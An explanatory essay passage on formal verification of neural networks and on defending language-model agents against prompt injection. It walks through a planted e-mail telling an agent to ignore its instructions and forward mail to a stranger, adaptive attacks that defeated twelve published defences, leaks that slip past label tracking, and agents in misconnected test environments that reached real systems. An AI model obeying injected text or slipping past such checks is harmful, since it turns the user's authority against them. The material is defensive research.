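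The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner's total score implies that it solved at least one of the 18 problems about VGG16. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out that even a very small language model has a few billion parameters and calls proofs about its weights "completely intractable". That is at least ten times as many parameters as VGG16 has, and the gap in difficulty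 is larger than the parameter counts suggest. When a property covers only a tiny region of inputs, most units stay on or stay off throughout that region, so even a large network may be easy to check there, but people would want a safety property of a language model to hold for every possible conversation.

### Certified robustness

Researchers have no formula for what a picture shows, so they usually prove a substitute property called *local robustness*. A network is robust at an image x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to x and to every image x′ in which no colour value differs from x by more than δ. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and at which a tool has proved it robust within δ.

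CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 colour values. If each value may move up or down by up to 2 steps out of 255, a change that is hard to see, one photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷² variants, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that researchers had trained specifically to be provable. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each image.

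| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These networks' guarantees come with lower accuracy, since ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The wide network in the second row may be more robust than the standard network. If every undecided image were robust, its share would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network was harder for the tool to verify, so a developer who chooses a network by its certified accuracy may be choosing the one that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

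Each proof covers only a single photograph and versions of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small limit. It does not cover new photographs. The proof no longer applies if a pedestrian turns around or it starts to rain, because nearly every pixel then changes by more than the limit.

One set of problems in the competition applies the same idea to text. Its creators took sentences such as "are you a robot?", generated many rewordings, and converted each into 30 numbers. The tool must prove that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all these rewordings. This property is precisely defined in terms of numbers, but the box may miss other rewordings and include sentences with a different meaning.

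### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Most of these tools reason about real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. A computer that works from left to right in double precision, rounding down, gets 0 because double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it first subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ and then adds 1, it gets 1.

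Suppose a network should raise an alarm whenever this sum exceeds 0.5. A proof in real arithmetic would show that the alarm always sounds, but it would never sound on the first computer. Few networks contain such extreme numbers by accident, though someone could plant them. The order of additions can also differ between processors, and even between runs on the same processor. *TAO* (2025) cites research showing that real-number proofs can certify networks that fail when they run in ordinary computer arithmetic.

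Some tools check the program code with its actual rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they do not scale well to large networks. Developers then either use a model with unlimited precision or replace proof with testing. Rounding was also a problem for Reluplex. It used rounded arithmetic for speed and corrected its figures when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

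The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Judges had previously accepted counterexamples that broke a property's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly. If its output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the judges do not use the result against a tool that reported a proof.

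Some tools were wrong for other reasons. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The true numbers may be higher, because the judges usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proof, but the competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The whole tool, including its GPU code, is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

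### The network and the aircraft together

A correct proof about the network does not guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart. For example, one property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternates between advising a weak left and a weak right turn every second satisfies this property, but the drone turns 1.5° one way and then 1.5° back, so it continues almost straight towards the intruder.

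To rule this out, the proof has to include the *closed loop*, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position becomes the network's next input. One method starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, finds all the advice the network could give there, and calculates where the aircraft could be at the next step. If repeating this never leads to a collision, the system is safe within the model. The tool has to enclose each set in a simpler shape, which tends to make the sets grow, so it may report a collision that could never happen.

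*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two such systems safe, but these were simplified public examples inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for larger aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the ACAS Xu prototype itself, working backwards from collisions to the earlier situations that could lead to them. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight.

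The analysis covers an approximation of the closed loop, with positions and speeds rounded to a grid. But the result is more worrying because the assumptions were generous and real flights are harder. By then researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks, nearly always studying the network alone rather than in the closed loop.

A newer approach uses invariants again. Engineers train a second network as a *certificate*, which plays the same role as the safety margin in a control barrier function. A tool then has to prove that no state the certificate marks as safe breaks the safety rule, and that the system can never leave the states marked as safe. If both hold, it doesn't matter that nobody wrote the certificate or understands it. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks of this kind, but they had only two to six state variables and networks of up to 4,000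 parameters.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems in general. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For collision avoidance, the world model would be the equations of motion of both aircraft, the specification would be a minimum distance between them, and the verifier would be one of the closed-loop tools.

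The evidence can be a proof that harm is impossible, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. They argue that tests alone are not enough for dangerous systems, because testers can miss serious failures and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

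Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which gave them a guarantee about the program but not about the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Bridge builders also get estimates rather than guarantees from their models, so the history of bridges is better evidence for careful modelling than for proof.

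Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models or measure the starting conditions they need. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on the post replied that the proposals address a narrower question, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can be built so that it provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That is much easier to specify, though it would not stop a pathogen that nobody has listed.

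Nora Ammann, who later directed a British research programme based on the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need only be a *sound overapproximation*, not exact. Such a model allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. That claim can be true and useful without a simulation of every molecule or complete data about the starting conditions.

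This works well for aircraft, up to a point. Suppose an intruder flies at 200 m/s and we assume nothing about its course. After 10 seconds it could be anywhere within 2 km of where it started, and after a minute anywhere within 12 km. We cannot prove that a slow drone will avoid a faster aircraft whose pilot might be chasing it. The model therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder does, and the guarantee then depends on an unproven assumption about pilots. Ammann accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods, and suggests that the system switch to a safe mode if a new proof is not ready in time.

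Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the world with the model and hands control to a backup if they differ. One critic in the comments thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Line 14 of the Paris Métro used both a proof and a run-time check. But the backup must still be able to recover when the monitor notices that the model is wrong.

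The proposal is weakest where AI systems deal with people. Another commenter asks how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, the verifier has to reject all messages, because any of them might lead to harm. Excluding some reactions requires a justification, and no theory of psychology is good enough to provide one.

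Software has a similar problem. A commenter on Dickson's post asks how to specify that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, would instead rebuild the database and other infrastructure so that people can prove it resists attack. This avoids having to predict the attacker, though older systems would remain exposed during the transition.

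### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to show that powerful AI could control valuable real systems with a "gatekeeper" checking its actions against a world model. In April 2025 nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

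The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) said it had stopped looking for a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. It now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so it would probably have rejected every applicant. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications but let the existing projects finish. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.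 Some theoretical work on certificates for learned controllers continues, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA cancelled the larger trial before it began, so none of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme has moved from power grids and supply chains to software, where the world model is easiest to write and proof already has a good record.

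### Replacing the network with a program

Another option is to use a network to discover a good method and then run a verified program instead of the network, since AI systems can now write programs together with machine-checked proofs. Max Tegmark describes a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers, and an automated method analyzed it and produced a Python program that does the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. They didn't have to prove that the program matches the network, because the program replaces it.

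An AI system could try to write a short set of steering rules for ACAS Xu and prove them safe in the closed loop. ACAS Xu looks like a good candidate for this because its inputs have a clear meaning, its aim can be stated as a distance, and its network replaced a table only to save memory. Each rule would have a reason behind it, so the proof could use invariants, as seL4's does, instead of searching through patterns of which network units are on or off.

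The program would also have to be practical to fly with. Rules that order a strong turn whenever an aircraft appears might be easy to prove safe, but they would order too many unnecessary turns. The original table balances the risk of collision against the number of unnecessary alerts, and a compact program may not do this as well. Engineers would have to measure the difference, since a proof of safety does not cover it.

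*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests a limit to this approach. A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. A program extracted from a face-recognition network would probably be either much less accurate than the network or almost as large and obscure. Even if the program were readable, there would be no specification to check it against. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that addressing the risks of those tasks will require other methods.

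A drone that has to spot intruders with a camera needs both learned and verified software. A neural network can estimate where the intruder is, and a verified program can decide how to turn, or at least block dangerous turns as a shield does. Engineers could then prove that the drone keeps a safe distance as long as the estimate is within, say, 50 metres of the intruder's true position. They would still need testing to find out how often the estimate is that accurate.

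## Language-model agents: rules on actions against attack detectors

A shield can block a drone's dangerous turn because it can calculate the distance between two aircraft. People now let language-model agents read their mail, send messages and pay bills, but nobody has a formula for identifying a dangerous e-mail.

### One malicious e-mail

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. The program that surrounds the language model, often called the *harness*, runs a loop:

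1. It sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as `read_emails` and `send_email`.
2. The model answers with either a final reply to Ana or a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
3. If the model requested a call, the harness makes it and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The loop repeats until the model gives a final reply.

The model only produces text. Its requests affect the outside world only when the harness carries them out in step 3.

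In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if one of the e-mails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. Once the agent has read the e-mail, this text is in the same conversation as Ana's request. If the model obeys it, the harness forwards the message with Ana's authority, and the agent becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in data that a language model reads, and the model follows them.

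Parameterised queries rely on SQL's grammar to stop SQL injection. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary language has no such grammar and that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. They cite measurements in which neither prompts nor further training reliably made models keep instructions and data apart. Developers can try to recognise or resist the attack in the text, or limit what the agent may do after reading it.

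### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

By 2025 researchers had published many defences that work on the text or the model. Most reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. They looked for attacks through automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. Some of the 12 defences target *jailbreaks*, in which the user rather than a third party tries to make the model break its rules.

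| Family | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text reminds the model of its task or its limits | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier screens what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
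| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

By contrast, MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of fixed attacks, and the prompting defences let through as little as 1%. Cohen's warning about virus scanners also applies here.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker a lot of computing power and, against the filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and few criminals would have both. The percentages can't be compared between defences, because the tests differed. But the contest's participants had only limited information, and together they broke every case in a selected set, of which the automated search broke 69%. Filters still block unsophisticated attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider them a useful part of a larger defence.

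### Repeated attempts and newer models

Developers have since trained their models to resist injections much better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against the 2025 Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ.

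| Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The reported rate grows more slowly, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of cases, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would fit too. In any such mixture, an attacker who has failed many times does better by switching targets than by continuing, and users whose cases are easy to attack face a higher risk than the average.

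Resistance to attack also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For browser use, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

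Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, does much better. TechFeed reports that attacks on a newer Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate for the previous model, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%. These figures are not comparable with those for Opus 4.5, because the new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had near-perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on the new benchmark.

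This is a big improvement, but the benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attacks, and a patient attacker can design new ones for a particular agent. If we treat the 129 scenarios as a random sample, seeing no successful attacks in them is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. As with memory tagging, an attacker can also try once on many targets. At a success rate of 0.2%, one e-mail to each of 100,000 people's agents would hijack about 200 of them.

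In a public challenge, 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. Commenting on the result, Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term, still advised against using an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

### The same e-mail in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, takes into account that the model may obey the malicious e-mail and limits what can happen next. It gives every piece of data two labels. The *integrity* label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read it:

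trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ⊔ {Ana, Ben, Dev} = {Ana, Ben}

The conversation also has a label, the join of the labels of everything in it. FIDES cannot determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's answer, so it gives the answer the label of the whole conversation.

Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a security policy. In the tests that Costa and colleagues ran, `send_email` had to meet at least one of two conditions:

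- The model requested the call in a trusted conversation.
- All recipients may read the message, and it contains no untrusted link.

Suppose the agent simply reads Ana's mail. The text is untrusted, so the conversation becomes untrusted. If the model then tries to forward a private message to the stranger, both conditions fail and the harness blocks the action.

But Ana's own request now fails as well, because of the one malicious e-mail. The tests treat an e-mail's sender and recipients as the people who may read it. The malicious e-mail has the readers {Ana, stranger}, and the project e-mails have {Ana, Ben, Chloe}. The join for a summary of all of them is {Ana}, so the harness does not send it to Ben.

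FIDES solves this by hiding untrusted text from the main model:

```
step                                    model sees     conversation

1  Ana makes her request                full text      trusted
2  read_emails                          #emails        trusted
3  isolated model summarises #emails    #summary       trusted
4  send_email(Ben, #summary)            check passes   trusted
```

In step 2 the harness stores the text in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation. In step 3 it gives the text to a second, isolated model that has no tools. This model may follow instructions in the malicious e-mail, but the worst it can do is write a bad summary. When the main model chooses the tool and the recipient in step 4, the conversation contains only Ana's request and the names of two variables. The conversation is still trusted, so the call meets the first condition,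 and the harness inserts the summary just before sending the call. FIDES hides only data that would change the conversation's label, so the main model can still see trusted details, such as a date that the mail system generated.

Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way can enforce *explicit secrecy*, and a harness can combine it with safety properties about the sequence of calls. Take the steps of one run and let g be their combined effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

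if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data

A run that copies Ana's salary into a public message breaks this rule, because two sets of data with different salaries would produce different messages. But suppose the agent looks up the salary and posts "done" only if it is above $100,000. The effect g of a run that posts is to post "done" whatever the salary, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, even though anyone who sees the post and knows the condition learns that Ana earns more than $100,000.

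Noninterference would forbid this leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it too strict for agents, because under it an agent that had read anything private could take almost no public actions.

### When the next step depends on the e-mail

Ana's request already determines which tools the agent has to call. A task is *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final reply solve it whatever the data contain, and *data-dependent* if different data require different calls. For example, Ana might ask the agent to check her mail for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar if it finds one. The main model then needs information about the e-mails to choose the next call.

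FIDES can limit how much the main model learns. The isolated model answers only "yes" or "no", and the harness passes that answer to the main model. One untrusted bit is too small to contain an instruction, so the security policy may let the agent continue. Anyone who can e-mail Ana can still cause a "yes" and put a meeting in her calendar, but that is close to what she asked for. More questions give an attacker more influence, since ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 courses of action.

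A few bits are not enough if Ana asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. The main model has to read the file, which makes the conversation untrusted, so the harness blocks the payment. Allowing the payment would mean giving up the guarantee.

Costa and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's 2024 model o1 completed when there was no attack.

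| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Checks, but no hidden text | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| Share of tasks that are data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

FIDES loses the most in banking and chat, where many tasks are data-dependent. In banking it completed 56.2% of the tasks, the same as the share that are data-independent, so a better model would probably not help much without a looser policy. Office and travel tasks have more room for improvement, because models often failed to use the variables correctly. Restricting the isolated model to yes-or-no answers might have made some of the data-dependent tasks possible, but the tests did not do this.

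In the attack tests, which used the older GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. When text was hidden but no checks were applied, 21 still succeeded because the main model could look inside a variable. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues excluded them because they did not break the security policy, and reported zero. That result therefore does not rule out attacks that do harm within the policy.

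### Progent and its replication

Developers have to build an agent around FIDES. *Progent* (2025) describes a checker that can be added to existing agents with little change. It ignores where data came from and compares each tool call's name and arguments with a list of rules. For Ana's request, the rules might be:

```
allow    read_emails
allow    send_email     if the recipient is Ben
forbid   all other calls and tell the model about the refusal
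```

The last rule includes the fallback action. These rules stop the agent from sending anything to the stranger, whatever the model has read, but they don't stop it from sending Ben a private message he shouldn't see.

Progent's developers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. These attacks were fixed, and good results on such attacks had been misleading for the 12 earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also wrote an adaptive attack on the part of Progent that updates the rules.

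| | Banking | Chat | Office | Mean attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to fool Progent also made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may be due to a weak attack. They used one handwritten attack template and only eight user tasks in each area. Attacks on the office tasks failed even without a defence, so those tasks lower the averages without testing Progent. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 40% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

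In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small adaptive search against a related system, and the search failed on all 30 targets outside the agent's authority. But Narisetty and colleagues knew of no independent study that had attacked such systems as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the 12 detectors and similar defences.

There is still good reason to expect rules on actions to hold up better. A filter has to predict how a text will affect a language model, whereas Progent only compares an address with Ben's. An attacker can't get past that comparison with clever wording, so they have to find a harmful action that the rules allow or get the rules changed.

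An attacker may be able to get the rules changed. A language model can write Progent's rules from the user's request and update them after a tool returns its result, since the task may turn out to need another tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that instructions planted in such a result could cause the update to loosen the rules. Progent would still enforce the updated rules exactly, but the attacker would have influenced what they allow.

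### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Label tracking can also go wrong inside the harness. In CaMeL, a relative of FIDES, the main model writes a small program and the harness tracks labels as it runs. Consider this version of an example that dates from the 1970s:

```
rich = true
poor = true
if balance > limit    then poor = false
if poor               then rich = false
if rich               then send an e-mail
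```

The balance is secret. If it is above the limit, `poor` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` remains true and keeps its public label. The harness allows the e-mail because it appears to depend only on public data. No e-mail goes out if the balance is low, so the recipient learns from the e-mail that the balance is high. The harness misses the leak because it updates labels only for assignments that the program carries out.

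*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this flaw in CaMeL and presents LLMbda, a programming language for agents that prevents it. Every value has a label, and every step of a program updates the labels. If a decision based on a secret would change a public conversation, the program stops. The interpreter is also the harness that calls the model, and machine-checked proofs in Lean cover it.

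The main theorem is a form of noninterference that also works for integrity. Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted data, such as the text of an e-mail, and look only at results with a trusted label. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of these results. If both runs are certain to finish, the probabilities are identical. If they might not finish, for example because the harness blocks a step, then

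½ Σ |P₁(r) − P₂(r)| ≤ (s₁ + s₂) / 2

where the sum is over all visible results r, and s₁ and s₂ are the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. If these are 10% and 30%, the left side can be at most 0.2.

The theorem holds whatever the model answers, so even a malicious e-mail that completely controls those answers cannot change a trusted result except by stopping the run. A stop can reveal one bit of a secret, and a program that keeps restarting the agent can leak the rest bit by bit. Garby and colleagues found a retry loop of this kind around CaMeL.

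Practical agents need exceptions, so an LLMbda programmer can *endorse* an untrusted value, which makes it count as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets. Reviewers can find every endorsement in the program's text, but they must judge themselves whether each one is justified. The theorems also don't show that the labels are correct or that the model does its job well. The harness presumably relies on Lean's runtime too, where the attack on lean-zip exposed a memory flaw.

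On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. The theorem does not rule out such attacks, because they can work through an endorsed value or an action that the policy allows.

### Who writes the rules and assigns the labels

Few Java developers could list the permissions that one program needed, and the permissions an agent needs change with every request. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and post a report in a particular code repository. Hidden text in one of the files names a different repository. A rule that allows the agent to post reports would also allow it to post there.

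Their system, IntentCap, specifies which source may fill in each part of a tool call. The PDF files may supply text for the report, but only the user may supply the repository's name. A language model proposes the permissions for each task, and an ordinary program checks that they don't exceed what the user authorised. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe actions. When they treated all sources alike, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested IntentCap against adaptive attackers, and it still depends on users to state clearly what they authorise.

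A good rule can also fail if data is labeled wrongly. Most of these systems trust whatever the user enters, even text pasted from a web page. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label untrusted data, the system trusts it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector approves it. This would make more tasks possible, but the guarantee would then be no better than the detector.

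Checking software before installing it doesn't solve the problem either. Agents can load *skills*, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. Li and colleagues describe two e-mail skills that a code review cannot tell apart because their code is identical. The instructions in one are to fill in a fixed template, while those in the other are to copy a password from the conversation into the message. *PACE* therefore checks each call just before it runs, when the actual message is available. Like seL4's proof, its guarantee applies only to a particular configuration. That configuration is strict, but the published tests used a more permissive one that can restore some blocked calls.

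The checks also have to cover every route to the outside world, a requirement called complete mediation. An agent that can run its own programs may be able to open a network connection without calling `send_email`, so IntentCap adds rules in the operating system. In 2026, some companies' test environments for agents failed this requirement because they were mistakenly connected to the internet, and agents reached real systems without passing the intended barrier.

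### Harm without a forbidden action

In FIDES, the malicious e-mail can still make the isolated model write a false summary. If Ben reads in the summary that a supplier has a new bank account, he may send money there himself. No rule on the agent's actions can prevent this, because the agent did what Ana requested. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted, so the harness could display a warning. But every summary of outside e-mail would carry the same warning, and people would probably learn to ignore it.

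Some harmful actions look just like useful ones. Suppose Ana lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger could then get it with either an injected command or an ordinary request. Noninterference would forbid both. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if injections reveal only what a stranger could also learn from the imaginary agent. Under this definition, an injection may make the agent send the calendar, but not add a password-reset code to the reply.

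Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if its first read of untrusted text makes the monitor permanently remove every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that whether the model obeys it doesn't depend on secrets or the monitor's responses. But an agent that loses `send_email` this way cannot reply to the e-mail it has just read.

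Asking the user for approval can restore the tool, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If Ana approves the next e-mail without specifying its contents, an injected call can use her approval to send private data. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the injected call can only send what she approved. Dongol's definition does not cover injections that do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting files. It also excludes agents in which the model chooses every call, as in the loop that handled Ana's request.

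An agent can also do harm without an attacker. If Ana asks it to delete last year's e-mails and the model deletes this year's instead, FIDES allows the deletion because the conversation is trusted. Its integrity check depends on who could have influenced the model, so it gives no protection against the model's own mistakes. Progent's rules apply whatever the reason for a call and could restrict deletion to last year's e-mails, but someone would have to write that rule before the agent starts.
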